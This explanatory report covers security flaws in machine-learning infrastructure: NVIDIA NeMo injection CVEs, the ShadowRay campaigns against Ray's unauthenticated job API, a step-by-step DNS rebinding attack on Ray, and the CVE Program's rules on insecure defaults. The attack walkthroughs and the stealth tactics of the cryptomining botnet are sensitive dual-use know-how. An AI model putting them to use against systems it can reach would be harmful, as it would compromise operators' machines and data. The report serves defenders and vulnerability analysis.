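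Five of the injection records that NVIDIA published for NeMo in 2026 compare as follows. None of them names the dangerous call.

| CVE ID | Component | Input | Weakness type | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-33246 | ASR Evaluator | A configuration parameter | CWE-77 | 2.6.1 |
| CVE-2025-33249 | A voice-preprocessing script | "Malicious input" | CWE-77 | 2.6.1 |
| CVE-2025-33251 | Not given | Not given | CWE-94 | 2.6.1 |
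| CVE-2026-24155 | Not given | Not given | CWE-94 | 2.7.3 |
| CVE-2026-24252 | Not given | Not given | CWE-78 | 2.7.3 |

The most useful record is the one for the ASR Evaluator, which measures how accurately a model transcribes speech. CIRCL's *FKIE_CVE-2025-33246* (2026) places the flaw in a configuration parameter and lists the same access requirements as those for CVE-2026-24155. A team that never uses the evaluator could reasonably treat the update as less urgent, at least for this flaw. The weakness types are less dependable. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-33249* (2026) describes the flaw in the voice script as code injection but classifies it as command injection. GCVE's copy of CVE-2025-33251 describes only the outcome, remote code execution, so only the classification indicates the cause.

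NVIDIA's bulletin of 16 June 2026 covered a code injection flaw, an operating system command injection flaw and a deserialization flaw. The UAE Cyber Security Council (2026) reported that day that version 2.7.3 fixed all three. The flaws have the same vector and a score of 7.8, so almost the only difference between them is the weakness type. NVIDIA did not publish the record for the command injection, MITRE's *CVE-2026-24252* (2026), until 27 July, 41 days after the bulletin. The delay probably did little harm, because the records for the other two flaws already included advice to install the same version.

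NVIDIA found similar mistakes in tutorials. The UAE Cyber Security Council's *Security Updates* (2026) lists code injection flaws in two tutorials for Megatron Bridge, a library for converting models between Hugging Face's format and NVIDIA's. One tutorial merges datasets and the other shuffles them. Version 0.2.2 fixes both tutorials, but updating the library won't fix code that people have copied from them into their own projects.

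### When the user can already run code

One objection to many of these records is that anyone who can edit a training script or its settings can already run code, so injection would give an attacker nothing new.

When a developer runs a script for herself and types a strange folder name, the shell acts with rights she already has. Red Hat rated a use of `shell=True` in PyTorch's release-notes script as high severity because someone could inject commands through the name of a branch (a line of development in the code's history). But PyTorch's own developers run that script, so an attacker would gain something only by getting them to use a branch name the attacker had chosen.

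Such calls are still worth replacing, because the fix is small and also makes the script work with folders named `R&D`. A script written for one user may also later run on input from a web form. In mid-2026, ONNX Runtime's developers replaced `os.system` with an argument list in a training helper script and added tests to check that the shell call is not reintroduced.

A person who enters a value in a web form may have no account on the machine, but the command runs with the rights of whoever started the tool. Even someone who uses kohya_ss alone on a home computer can be exposed, because Gradio's `share=True` option creates a tunnel from the user's machine to the internet so that other people can try the form. Trail of Bits' *Auditing Gradio 5, Hugging Face's ML GUI framework* (2024) says that Gradio's users can't be expected to configure standard web protections themselves. A person who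 shares a form to show a friend some pictures is unlikely to realize that it can let strangers run commands.

A stronger objection is that people who can start a training job through a form can often run code in some other way. LLaMA-Factory also ran code supplied with any model the user named, so fixing the results folder flaw didn't make the form safe to expose. That is a reason to fix both flaws and require a login.

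If users of a shared job queue may submit any script, injection adds little unless the job runs under an account with more privileges than their own. If they may only choose settings for an approved script, injection lets them run their own code or commands.

NeMo runs on shared machines of this sort. In its *Security Notice*, Singapore's national supercomputing centre (NSCC) told users to upgrade NeMo by 8 October 2025 because of earlier code injection flaws. The 2026 vectors, with local access and low privileges, would fit an attacker who has an account on such a machine. But the attacker would gain little by injecting a command into their own job, so they would have to get a value into someone else's, perhaps through a team's shared settings file. NVIDIA's records don't describe any such route, which makes it hard to judge how serious the flaws are.

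The objection is weakest for a downloaded recipe, a settings file that someone publishes so that others can repeat a training run, because its author has no access to the machines of the people who use it. A careful developer might read a stranger's script before running it, and can at least tell that a field for set-up commands, like the one in Ray's cluster files, contains commands. She has much less reason to inspect a folder name in a long list of numeric settings.

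## Job servers that run code for anyone who can reach them

A cluster job server is meant to run commands. Its users send it programs, and it finds machines with free processors, starts the programs there and collects the output. Blocking submitted code would make the server useless, so the problem differs from a folder name ending up in a shell command, which developers can fix without taking anything away from their users.

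Plenty of reputable software also runs whatever commands its users send. SSH, the standard way to log in to another machine, does so only after checking a key or password. Until November 2025, the open-source version of Ray had no such check built in.

### How Ray runs a job

In a Ray cluster, one machine, called the head node, keeps track of the others. It also hosts the dashboard, normally on port 8265, and the Jobs API, through which other programs submit work.

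Suppose the developer at the insurance company has tested her training script on her laptop and wants to run it overnight on eight machines. Her laptop sends the head node a web request with the command that starts the script and a description of the packages it needs. The head node runs the command, and the script sends parts of its work to Ray, which passes them to worker processes on whichever machines have the right processors free. She can close her laptop and read the output on the dashboard in the morning.

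Oligo Security, which sells security software, reports in *Thousands of publicly exposed Ray servers compromised* that Ray runs jobs of any kind, including shell commands as well as training scripts. This is convenient because researchers constantly change their scripts, and many jobs begin by copying data or installing a package. But it means that Ray has no list of approved programs to check a request against.

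Ray relies on its operator to put the cluster on a closed network, and it trusts everyone inside. In practice, every host and service on that network is authorised to submit work (Saglam, 2026, *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing*). At the insurance company, that could include a forgotten test server or a visitor's laptop.

### A missing check becomes remote code execution

In late 2023, the security companies Bishop Fox and Protect AI and the researcher Sierra Haex reported five flaws to Anyscale, the company that maintains Ray. Anyscale fixed four in version 2.8.1. The fifth, CVE-2023-48022, is that the Jobs API has no authorisation. Anyscale disputes that this is a vulnerability.

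An attacker only needs to be able to reach the head node over the network. They send the same kind of request that the developer's laptop sends, but with their own command, and the head node runs that command with the privileges of the Ray process. Oligo Security found that many of the clusters ran with root privileges.

Whether outsiders can reach the head node depends partly on which network interfaces its software listens on, a setting few users think about. A program that listens only on the loopback interface, also known as localhost, accepts connections only from programs on the same machine, while one that listens on all interfaces also accepts them from any other machine that can reach the computer.

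Many of the ready-made Ray deployments that Oligo examined on GitHub had the dashboard listening on all interfaces and also forwarded its port, which could put it on the internet. Oligo also criticised Ray's own Kubernetes guide for encouraging people to expose the dashboard. The industry experts Oligo consulted hadn't heard of the Jobs API. This evidence is anecdotal, but it suggests that some operators who exposed the dashboard thought it only displayed charts.

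### The first ShadowRay campaign

Oligo's researchers discovered attacks exploiting the flaw, and the company named both the flaw and the attacks ShadowRay. MITRE's *ShadowRay* (2024), an entry in a public catalogue of attackers' methods, dates the campaign from September 2023 to March 2024 and lists education, cryptocurrency and biopharma among the sectors affected.

The starting date is less certain than the entry suggests. The first cryptocurrency miner that Oligo noticed had been installed on 21 February 2024. Oligo's researchers then found that an internet address linked to the miner had been accepting connections on the relevant port since 5 September 2023, and inferred that the break-ins might have begun then. If so, attackers were using the flaw before it was publicly disclosed. But the address could have served some other purpose for the first few months.

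Most of the compromised clusters were mining cryptocurrency or had a reverse shell, which is a connection from the victim's machine back to the attacker that lets the attacker keep running commands. One attacker's account ranked 148th of 3,216 in its mining pool, a group of miners who share their earnings.

Oligo also found database passwords, SSH keys, and tokens for OpenAI, Hugging Face, Slack and the payment company Stripe on the machines. The job history on some clusters showed that attackers had copied files of scrambled passwords, but for most of the other secrets Oligo describes only what someone with access could have done. For instance, an attacker with a stolen Hugging Face token could replace a company's published model with one that runs malicious code when other people load it. Oligo also warned that attackers could have tampered with models during training, but it reported no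 case of this.

Oligo reported thousands of compromised servers in its headline and hundreds of compromised clusters in the article. These figures are compatible because each cluster contains many machines. Oligo also estimated that the affected computing power was worth almost a billion dollars, based on rental prices. The most expensive machine on Amazon's cloud rented for $858,480 a year, so a billion dollars would rent about 1,165 of them for a year. This estimate is much less useful than the counts because it doesn't measure what the victims lost or the attackers earned, and both amounts were probably far smaller.

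### The second campaign

Ray's users had no patched version to install, so the same attack still worked in November 2025. That month, Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025), both at Oligo, described another campaign in *ShadowRay 2.0*. They attribute it to different attackers, who used the name IronErn440 and may have been active since September 2024.

The attackers first sent many Ray servers a job that did nothing except contact an address they controlled. If a server made contact, the attackers knew it would run their commands. When a later job failed, they could read the error messages on the victim's dashboard and correct their code.

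Once the attackers had access to a cluster, they used Ray to list its working machines and submit a job to each one. They didn't have to break into the other machines separately, because Ray is designed to distribute work across a cluster. Lumelsky and Elbaz describe the result as a self-propagating botnet, a network of hijacked machines under common control, which spread from one exposed cluster to another.

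The attackers again mainly wanted to mine cryptocurrency, preferably on clusters with NVIDIA's A100 GPUs. Their code measured a cluster's resources and requested about 60% of them, presumably so that the owner's work would keep running and nobody would investigate. But several compromised clusters had processors running at 99%. In one cluster, Ray's dashboard reported that the GPUs were idle while the miner was using almost 24 GB of GPU memory, so an operator who relied on the dashboard would have missed it.

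Several criminal groups were competing for the same clusters. Their scripts shut down rival miners and sometimes any other program that used a lot of processor time, which on a training cluster could easily be a training job. The attackers also stole data and installed tools to keep their access.

Hijacked machines checked for new instructions every 15 minutes, at first on GitLab, a code-hosting site. GitLab removed the attackers' account on 5 November 2025, and by 10 November they had moved to GitHub. They lost that repository on 17 November and opened another the same day. Lumelsky and Elbaz think a language model wrote much of the attack code, because it had the tidy explanatory comments and error handling that such models tend to produce. This is plausible, but the attack would also have worked with code written by people.

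*ShadowRay 2.0* reports that more than 230,000 Ray servers were exposed to the internet, compared with a few thousand at the time of the first campaign. This is the paper's most quoted number. It comes from Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, and counts servers that answered from a public address. Some later reports wrongly presented it as a count of compromised machines. Lumelsky and Elbaz say they confirmed only a portion of the servers as vulnerable or compromised, and they don't give its size. Some of the servers were honeypots, decoys that researchers run to watch attackers. Publicity about ShadowRay may have led people to set up more honeypots, so part of the growth may not reflect real clusters.

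Even a much smaller number of real servers would mean that many operators had not followed Ray's instructions, 20 months after the first campaign became public.

### A web page that reaches the visitor's own machine

The victims of both campaigns had left their clusters open to the internet. But CVE-2025-62593 let an attacker use a web browser to reach even Ray servers that were behind a firewall or listened only on localhost.

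Browsers enforce the same-origin policy, which limits what a script on one website can do to another. An origin consists of the protocol (such as http), the host name and the port. A script on a page from one origin generally can't read replies from a different origin, and needs the other server's permission to send certain kinds of request. Without this rule, any page the developer visited could read the email she had open in another tab.

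The policy compares names, but computers connect to numerical addresses. The Domain Name System (DNS) translates one into the other, and whoever owns a name decides what address it gives. DNS rebinding takes advantage of this by changing the address behind a name while a page is open. Against Ray, the attack went as follows:

1. The developer is running Ray on her laptop. She visits a malicious page, or an ordinary page that displays a malicious advertisement. The browser looks up the host name, receives the address of the attacker's server, and loads a script from it on port 8265, the port that Ray also uses.
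2. The attacker changes the DNS answer, so that the same name now leads to the address every computer uses for itself.
3. The script sends a second request to the same name. The browser looks up the name again and connects to Ray on the laptop. The protocol, name and port haven't changed, so the browser treats Ray as part of the attacker's website and allows the request.
4. The request asks the Jobs API to run a command. Ray checks whether the request comes from a browser, wrongly concludes that it doesn't, and runs the command with the developer's rights.

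The check in the last step was Ray's defence against this sort of attack. Programs that fetch web pages normally identify themselves in a line of text called the User-Agent header, which begins with "Mozilla" in all common browsers. Ray rejected jobs from any program whose header began with that word. The developer's tools for submitting jobs aren't browsers, so the check didn't block them.

A comment in Ray's source code, reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-q279-jhrf-cc6v* (2025), calls the User-Agent check "very weak" but hard for a browser to bypass, on the grounds that scripts on a web page can't alter that header. But the Fetch specification, the standard for requests made by such scripts, allows them to set it, and Firefox and Safari follow the specification. A script in those browsers could therefore replace "Mozilla" with any other word. Chrome users were safe only because a bug made Chrome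 ignore this part of the standard.

Lumelsky first suggested that the header could be changed. The researcher JLLeitschuh, then at the security company Socket, added the DNS rebinding step and built a demonstration that worked on several home networks, though it could take a few attempts. OSV's *CVE-2025-62593* (2025) classifies the flaw as both code injection and cross-site request forgery (CWE-352), in which a website makes a visitor's browser send a request the visitor didn't intend.

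Anyscale fixed the flaw in Ray 2.52.0, released on 26 November 2025, by replacing the User-Agent check with what Saglam calls "proper browser-origin controls". Such controls can work because a browser also sends the host name from the address it is requesting, and page scripts can't change that name. In a rebinding attack, the host name is still the attacker's, so the server can refuse any request whose host name isn't "localhost". Anyscale has strengthened the browser checks further in later releases.

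### What "not exposed to the internet" leaves open

A firewall usually blocks connections that start outside the network and allows those that start inside. In a rebinding attack, the developer's browser connects to Ray from inside, and the only traffic that crosses the firewall is an ordinary visit to a website.

According to OSV's copy of the advisory, an attacker could also use the visitor's browser to reach Ray servers on other machines in a private company network. The DNS answer would then give the cluster's internal address, which the attacker would have to know or guess. At the insurance company, someone in accounting who had never heard of Ray could give an attacker access to the training cluster by opening a malicious web page.

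Saglam advises people who run Ray on a laptop to make it listen only on localhost, and writes that attackers exploited CVE-2025-62593 from another device on the same network. Listening only on localhost blocks connections from other devices, but it wouldn't have stopped the other attack he describes, in which the user's browser connects to Ray on localhost.

Browser makers have known about DNS rebinding for about 19 years but only recently began to limit it. Chrome now restricts websites' access to local networks, but its developers withdrew an earlier attempt, so an operator shouldn't depend on it. Some company networks also block DNS answers that point to internal addresses.

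On 17 August 2026, almost nine months after the fix, CISA added the flaw to its KEV catalog and gave US federal civilian agencies until 20 August to deal with it. The Next Web's *CISA orders a three-day patch* calls this one of the shortest deadlines the agency sets. CISA doesn't publish details of the attacks behind a listing, so it is unclear whether the attackers were after developers' laptops or used them to reach clusters, or how many people they affected. SC Media's *Critical vulnerability in Ray framework allows remote code execution* (2026) mentions both laptops and clusters, but only as possible targets.

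Saglam writes that upgrading is all that is needed to fix this flaw. But old copies can be hard to find, because Ray may be part of a container image (packaged software that people copy between machines), an automated test system or a notebook environment that someone set up months ago and left running. Upgrading also does not fix CVE-2023-48022. With default settings, Ray 2.52.0 still accepts jobs from anyone who can connect to it directly.

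### Ray's optional token

The same release added optional token authentication to close that gap. When it is turned on, Ray rejects any request to the cluster that doesn't include a secret string of characters, called a token. Ray's own components and command-line tools send the token automatically, so legitimate users rarely have to think about it.

This would have stopped the attackers in both ShadowRay campaigns unless they had first stolen a token. It also protects against DNS rebinding, because a script on a malicious page can reach Ray but can't read or guess the token. Unlike the User-Agent check, it doesn't depend on how a particular browser behaves.

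Anyscale's statements about whether token authentication is on by default have been confusing. On 21 November 2025 Saglam wrote that it would ship as "an opt-out", which normally means that a feature is on unless the user turns it off. The advisory for CVE-2025-62593, published five days later, describes it as disabled by default. In August 2026 Saglam called it "currently opt-in" and said Anyscale was working towards making it the default, but gave no date. An operator who read only the first announcement might wrongly believe that a new cluster was protected.

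Operators turn on token authentication by setting the environment variable `RAY_AUTH_MODE` to `token`. If a script starts Ray on a single machine, Ray creates a token and saves it in the user's home folder. KubeRay, the tool for running Ray on Kubernetes, creates one for each cluster. Someone who starts a cluster by hand has to generate the token and copy it to every machine. Ray stops with an error if it can't find one, so a forgotten token can't leave the cluster open unnoticed.

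All users of a cluster share one token, so it can't give a developer fewer rights than an administrator or show who submitted a job. Code that gets into a training process by another route, such as a malicious checkpoint, can probably read the token, because the process needs it to communicate with the rest of the cluster. Saglam recommends using the token together with a closed network.

Before version 2.52.0, operators who wanted a login for Ray had to put a proxy in front of it, a separate server that checks each visitor and passes on approved requests. This can work well if the software behind the proxy rejects requests that only look approved. GPUStack, a platform for managing AI models, appears to have had a problem with this. Security NEXT's *米当局、悪用確認脆弱性4件に注意喚起* (2026), a Japanese news report, says that CISA added the GPUStack flaw, CVE-2026-102895, to the KEV catalog on 9 November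 2026. Attackers could bypass GPUStack's authentication and act as administrators in certain proxy set-ups or by faking headers. Like Ray's browser check, GPUStack relied on information that the sender could change.

### GPT-SoVITS and the file named by the caller

Network services other than job servers can also run strangers' code. GPT-SoVITS, a tool for training a model to imitate a particular voice, can accept requests from other programs over a network. A request to an address ending in `/set_model` selects the model file that the tool loads.

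OffSeq's *CVE-2026-140281* (2026) describes unsafe deserialization at this address, a flaw published on 30 November 2026. The tool doesn't check who is calling, so someone without an account can name a file, and the tool will run any malicious pickle instructions in it while loading it. The developers meant to let callers choose a voice, but an attacker can end up with the same control over the machine as in Ray, whose developers meant to let callers run code.

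The attack is harder than submitting a job to Ray. VulnCheck, which assigned the CVE ID, rated the attack complexity as high, probably because the attacker must first get a malicious file to a place where the tool can open it, such as a shared folder or one that accepts uploads. That rating lowers the CVSS 3.1 score from 9.8 to 8.1. Under CVSS 4.0, the flaw scores 9.2. On the day of publication, OffSeq had found no public exploit code and no sign of attacks.

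GitHub Security Lab had already reported the same weakness in another part of GPT-SoVITS in 2025. The tool's web interface took model paths from dropdown menus and passed them to `torch.load`. As with other Gradio forms, a caller could send a value that wasn't in the menu. At least one function called `torch.load` without specifying weights_only mode, so PyTorch versions older than 2.6 loaded these files without it.

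A login would keep strangers away from `/set_model`, and a restricted loader would block the simplest malicious files even if a stranger got through. The tool could also accept only the names of models in a folder that callers can't write to, so they could still choose a voice. The record lists the affected releases as "through version 0", which looks like a placeholder, so users can't easily tell whether they need these protections. Until someone corrects the range, anyone who runs the tool's network interface should assume their copy is vulnerable and let only trusted machines connect to it.

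## When dangerous behaviour counts as a vulnerability

With its default settings, Ray runs code for anyone who can connect to it, and Anyscale doesn't consider this a vulnerability. PyTorch's developers take the same view of a checkpoint that runs code when someone loads it with `weights_only` turned off. The argument is about whether such behaviour belongs on the CVE list, since neither supplier disputes what its software does. This matters in practice because some companies track only flaws that have a CVE ID.

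### The formal definition

The CVE Program defines a vulnerability in two parts. The first is one or more weaknesses in a product that someone can exploit, harming confidentiality, integrity or availability. The second is a set of conditions or behaviours that "allows the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy". A security policy is a rule about who may do what, such as "only logged-in users may submit jobs". An explicit policy might appear in a manual, while an implicit one is a rule that people take for granted.

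The definition doesn't make clear whether a flaw has to meet both parts, or whose policy counts. The insurance company in the earlier example might forbid outsiders to run programs on its machines, while the software on those machines accepts jobs from anyone. An outsider who submits a job then violates the company's policy but not the software's.

Under the CVE Program's rules, other CNAs should agree when a supplier finds that its product has a vulnerability, but no matching rule applies when the supplier finds none. Minutes of the CVE Board (2026), which approves the rules, describe a case in which a supplier that was also a CNA at first denied that a reported problem was a vulnerability. Another CNA took the dispute to MITRE on the researcher's behalf and eventually published the record itself.

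Disagreements like this can delay a CVE ID. According to the same minutes, the 72-hour limit for assigning one should start only after someone has determined that a vulnerability exists.

In April 2025 the CVE Board (2025) planned to draft a rule that would make CNAs review an open-source project's security policy before assigning an ID. Under the narrower requirement in version 4.2.0 of the rules, CNAs must make reasonable efforts to understand a product's default settings, and should consider its documentation, general knowledge and common uses.

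### Disputed and rejected records

A supplier that disagrees with a published record can ask the responsible CNA to change it. Under a policy that the CVE Program (2022) adopted in September 2022, the CNA has three business days to acknowledge the objection and normally another five to decide. Any party can appeal to the CNA's Root and then to higher levels, up to the Council of Roots, whose decisions are final. The CVE Board (2025) was close to finishing a revised policy in May 2025, so these time limits may have changed.

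If the CNA concludes that there is no vulnerability, it can reject the record and replace the description with the reason. If the finder and the supplier disagree and neither can prove their case, the record can stay published with a "disputed" tag and an explanation. The tag can remain indefinitely, according to *CVE Records States and Tags*, an episode of the CVE Program's podcast, We Speak CVE.

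CVE records are rarely disputed. The yearly counts in runZero's *All American CVE Rejects* (2026) cover about 110,000 CVE IDs from 2023 to 2025. They add up to 351 records that were still disputed and 117 that CNAs had rejected after a dispute, most of them with IDs from 2024. Most disputed records are not rejected, so a disputed tag is a poor reason to ignore one.

At an October 2025 meeting of the CVE Board (2025), some participants suggested that a group with several perspectives should make the final decision in these cases. Others preferred to keep both views in the record and let users decide. The second approach has an advantage for a tool like Ray, because operators can learn from the supplier's objection what they must do to use the software safely.

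### The suppliers' argument

Suppliers who reject reports about trusted networks or files reason roughly as follows:

1. A vulnerability lets someone violate a security policy.
2. The tool's documented policy trusts everyone on its network, or every file that the user chooses to load.
3. Code that arrives from that network or file therefore violates nothing, however much damage it does.

Anyscale's *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023) makes this argument unusually frankly, describing Ray's purpose as providing "arbitrary remote code execution (RCE) as-a-service". It places the security boundary outside the cluster, so operators must keep untrusted machines from accessing the cluster.

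Anyscale applied this reasoning even to a flaw it fixed, in which a malformed web request made the dashboard run code. Anyone who could send that request could also have submitted the same code as an ordinary job, so the flaw gave them no new privileges. Anyscale therefore called the reported flaws bugs rather than vulnerabilities, and it didn't accept that the missing login was even a bug.

Anyscale also said it hadn't added a login because users might trust it too much and neglect to secure their networks. But it conceded that "reasonable minds can differ" and promised to add authentication as an extra layer of protection. Ray got optional token authentication almost two years later, and its documentation still warns that the token doesn't replace a closed network.

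This position has some basis in the CVE rules, under which behaviour with no security impact should not count as a vulnerability. One example of an impact is an increase in an attacker's access. If everyone who can reach a cluster is already entitled to run code on it, running code there doesn't increase anyone's access. Suppliers of general-purpose tools need some argument of this kind, because otherwise Python's ability to run Python programs would count as a vulnerability.

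The case against Anyscale depends on whom the attacker is compared with. Anyscale compares them with someone who is already allowed to use the cluster. But an attacker who has taken over a visitor's laptop at the insurance company gains the ability to run programs on the training machines through Ray. Few companies intend to give every device on the office network control of their GPUs.

The two ShadowRay campaigns show that the risk is real. If a CNA can't decide whether a behaviour is a vulnerability after a good-faith effort, the rules recommend that it assign a CVE ID so that people can at least identify and discuss the problem.

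### Unwritten policies, unread manuals and defaults

The word "implicit" in the definition weakens the suppliers' first two steps, because it means that unwritten policies count too. Most people would assume that a stranger may not run programs on a company's computers, even if no manual forbids it. But critics can claim an implicit policy against almost any behaviour they dislike. The CVE Program's *Process to Correct Counting Issues*, an older guide, acknowledges that "one person's vulnerability is another person's security hardening opportunity" and that a third person may see the same thing as intended.

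A product's own code can be firmer evidence of an unwritten policy. Ray used to reject job requests that appeared to come from web browsers. Its developers had evidently decided that websites should not be able to submit jobs, even though Ray trusted other programs on the same network. CVE-2025-62593 let a website submit them anyway. Anyscale accepted the report and fixed the flaw because it let an outsider cross a boundary that Anyscale itself had assumed.

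A supplier can reasonably expect the administrator of a large cluster to read a page called "Security" in the documentation, but it is less reasonable to expect this of someone who runs Ray on a laptop because it came with another package. A clear warning may move the blame from the supplier to the operator, but it doesn't protect the people whose claim letters are in the training data, who never had a manual to read.

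Documentation also has to be consistent. Ray's security page told operators to isolate their clusters, but Oligo Security criticised Ray's Kubernetes guide for encouraging people to expose the dashboard. An operator who used the guide could fairly claim to have followed the supplier's advice.

The strongest objection to relying on manuals is that a default setting affects everyone who never reads them. The database Apache CouchDB is a useful precedent. CIRCL's *CWE-1188* reproduces a 2022 record for versions before 3.2.2, in which an attacker could get administrator rights on a default installation without logging in. According to the record, CouchDB's documentation had always recommended a firewall. The record also includes the CouchDB team's thanks to the finder, which suggests that the supplier accepted the report.

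CouchDB's developers could therefore have made much the same excuse as Anyscale, but apparently didn't. The cases differ in that running strangers' programs is much closer to Ray's purpose than to a database's. Still, the CouchDB case shows that an insecure default can receive a CVE even when the warning about it is well known.

### The rule on insecure defaults

The CVE Program took several years to decide how to treat insecure default settings. In October 2022, the CVE Board's list of future topics included a possible vote on whether to allow CNAs to assign IDs for them (CVE Board, 2022). By May 2025, version 4.1.0 of the Program's rules recommended, in a single sentence, that CNAs treat insecure default settings as vulnerabilities. That sentence didn't define "insecure" or mention documentation.

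*Vulnerability determination for insecure default configurations*, a GitHub proposal by zmanion, described the problems with that sentence. People disagree about what is insecure, their opinions change, and suppliers might design their products badly just to avoid a CVE ID. The proposal considered leaving the rule alone, deleting it or rewriting it around an "element of surprise". Under the last option, a dangerous default that surprises users would be a vulnerability, but one that everyone knows about probably would not.

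Version 4.2.0, in force since 25 August 2026, uses the idea of surprise but keeps the general recommendation.

| Setting | What CNAs do under the 2026 rules |
|---|---|
| An insecure default in general | Should treat it as a vulnerability |
| A default with surprising or poorly documented security behaviour | Should treat it as a vulnerability |
| A default that allows direct exploitation | Should treat it as a vulnerability |
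| A default that is consistently well documented and widely known | May decide that it is not a vulnerability |
| A well-documented or commonly understood change that an authorised user makes to the default | Should not treat it as a vulnerability |
| A default that the supplier calls a vulnerability, or changes in order to fix one | Should agree with the supplier |

The draft rule recommended that CNAs not treat well-documented default settings as vulnerabilities, but the final rule only permits this. It also requires the documentation to be both consistent and widely known, so a warning in the manual isn't enough if few users know about it.

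Ray's missing login fits two rows of the table. It allows direct exploitation, which counts towards a vulnerability, but Anyscale can argue that its warnings are clear and well known enough for the exception. The rules include no order of priority for the two rows, so two careful CNAs could reach opposite decisions. The number of Ray servers reachable from the public internet suggests that many operators either don't know about the danger or disregard it, and only those who don't know about it support the critics' case.

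Anyscale plans to turn token authentication on by default, and how its release notes describe the change could affect whether the old default counts as a vulnerability. Under the rule in the last row, CNAs should agree that there was a vulnerability if Anyscale describes the change as a fix for one. The rule doesn't apply if Anyscale describes it as an extra layer of protection.

The rules also allow CNAs to recognise new vulnerabilities as attitudes change. They give the example of unencrypted network protocols, which engineers once accepted as normal. The lack of a login on job servers may likewise come to count as a vulnerability.

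The Program can't apply new rules to existing assignments or published records, so the 2026 exception is not in itself a reason to withdraw an old record for a well-documented default.

### Two CVE IDs for Ray's missing login

CVE-2023-48022, the record for the missing login, is still published despite Anyscale's objection. Tenable's copy notes that Anyscale considers the report "irrelevant" because the documentation says Ray is not for use outside a strictly controlled network. Readers can therefore learn about both the danger and the supplier's condition for avoiding it.

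The second ID, CVE-2025-34351, is no longer valid. Wiz's *CVE-2025-34351* reports that Jonathan Leitschuh, who had built the browser attack on Ray, argued that version 2.52.0 had not properly fixed the missing login because the new token was off by default. VulnCheck agreed and published the ID on 27 November 2025, the day after the release. VulnCheck's *Anyscale Ray v2.52.0 Token Authentication Disabled by Default Insecure Configuration* classifies the problem as an insecure default (CWE-1188) and scores it 9.3 under CVSS 4.0.

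Anyscale disputed CVE-2025-34351, and VulnCheck rejected the record on 2 December at MITRE's request. The NVD's change history shows that VulnCheck's only reason at first was that the assignment did not identify a valid vulnerability "based on the vendor's product security model". VulnCheck later added that the ID conflicted with CVE-2023-48022. CIRCL's *CVE-2025-34351 (GCVE-0-2025-34351)* (2025), last updated on 9 December, lists CVE-2023-48022 as the replacement.

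These two reasons don't fit together well. If Anyscale's security model means that a missing login isn't a vulnerability, the same reasoning should apply to CVE-2023-48022, which is still published. If that record is valid, the missing login is a vulnerability and already has an ID. The second reason is more convincing. When a fix is incomplete, the rules let a CNA either assign a new ID or keep the old one, so using a single ID for Ray's missing login is sensible.

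The first reason is harder to defend under the rules that applied at the time, which recommended treating insecure defaults as vulnerabilities and had no exception for documented ones. The recommendation wasn't binding, and MITRE may have had good grounds for departing from it, but the rejection notice doesn't give any. The notice also refers only to the supplier's model, although the definition covers implicit policies too.

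Using the older record could also lead someone who runs Ray 2.52.0 to conclude that the problem is gone, because its description names only versions 2.6.3 and 2.8.0. In February 2026, OSV's *GHSA-gx77-xgc2-4888* (2025), a copy of GitHub's advisory, still listed the rejected flaw with its score of 9.3. Whether a company gets an alert could therefore depend on which database its scanner uses.

Suppliers' policies carry even more weight in the CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot*, a six-month trial for AI companies whose models find flaws in other people's software. A participant may not assign an ID if attackers could reach the flaw only in an installation that is unsupported or has little real-world relevance. An open Ray cluster is arguably unsupported, since the manual forbids it. Read literally, the rule would have prevented a participant from assigning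 CVE-2023-48022, even though attackers used the flaw on real clusters. But the pilot also suggests asking whether a product should have exposed the function by default, so a participant might still hesitate to dismiss such a case.

### The same questions in PyTorch

PyTorch's distributed features raise the same question as Ray. CVE-2024-5480 describes code execution through PyTorch's RPC (remote procedure call) framework, which lets one machine in a training job call functions on another. The reported flaw is that PyTorch didn't restrict which functions a caller could name. Anyone who finds this ID in an older article should check its current status, because a CNA can later dispute or reject a record. CVE-2024-48063, a later record for similar behaviour, has a note saying that several parties dispute it.

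The suppliers' argument is somewhat stronger for PyTorch than for Ray. PyTorch warns in its security policy that these features are only for internal communication. People view Ray's dashboard, so operators have a reason to make it easy to reach. PyTorch workers' ports are for other machines in the same job, and hardly anyone has a reason to open them more widely. But a developer who starts a job with `torchrun` may never see the security policy, so it is doubtful whether the behaviour is "widely known" in the sense of the 2026 rules.

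Whether dangerous behaviour counts as a vulnerability depends heavily on what the supplier has promised, and `torch.load` is the clearest example. PyTorch documents that a malicious checkpoint can execute code when `weights_only` is off. The same outcome with `weights_only` on was assigned CVE-2025-32434, because PyTorch's developers had called that restricted mode secure.

Unfortunately, a supplier can reduce its number of CVE records by promising less, as PyTorch's developers have since done for `weights_only`. Since August 2026 the rules have also recommended that CNAs not treat a way around an "inherently imperfect" exploit mitigation as a vulnerability, unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific flaw. PyTorch's developers could argue that `weights_only` is such a mitigation, but the memory errors that researchers found would still count as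 vulnerabilities because each was a specific flaw in the code.

Developers who call `torch.load` unsafely have less of an excuse, because safer loading options exist. When products misuse another product's function and a secure way to use it exists, CNAs must assign a separate ID to each known vulnerable product. If there were no secure way, a single ID would have to cover them all. This rule helps explain why NeMo, Transformers4Rec and other tools have separate records for what looks like the same mistake.

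### Whether a model can have a CVE

If a downloaded model harms the person who loads it, the flaw could be in the model or the software that loaded it. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that it is nearly always in the software. Model weights are fixed numbers, and the code around them handles files, users and network connections. If a model in pickle format runs code when it loads, converting the weights to a safe format removes the danger, so any CVE ID should go to the framework.

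NVIDIA extends this to attacks on a model's behaviour, such as inputs that cause mistakes or queries that extract training data. It compares them with SQL injection, in which an application passes an attacker's text to a database as part of a command. The database works as designed, and the application is at fault. A CVE ID for one model would also give users little information, because almost any model is open to the same kinds of attack.

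The Program's own AI working group has reached a partly similar view, reporting in the October 2025 minutes that most problems arise in applications that use models rather than in the models themselves. StackAware's *How should we track AI vulnerabilities?* objects to a CISA proposal to track model flaws with something like the CVE system. It argues that CVE records already create too much noise and that the unpredictable behaviour of AI systems would make this worse.

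NVIDIA's argument relies on defining a vulnerability as a weakness that violates a "guarantee" of confidentiality, integrity or availability. The CVE definition is slightly broader and requires only a negative impact on one of them. A model that reveals customers' records harms confidentiality even if nobody guaranteed that the records would stay private.

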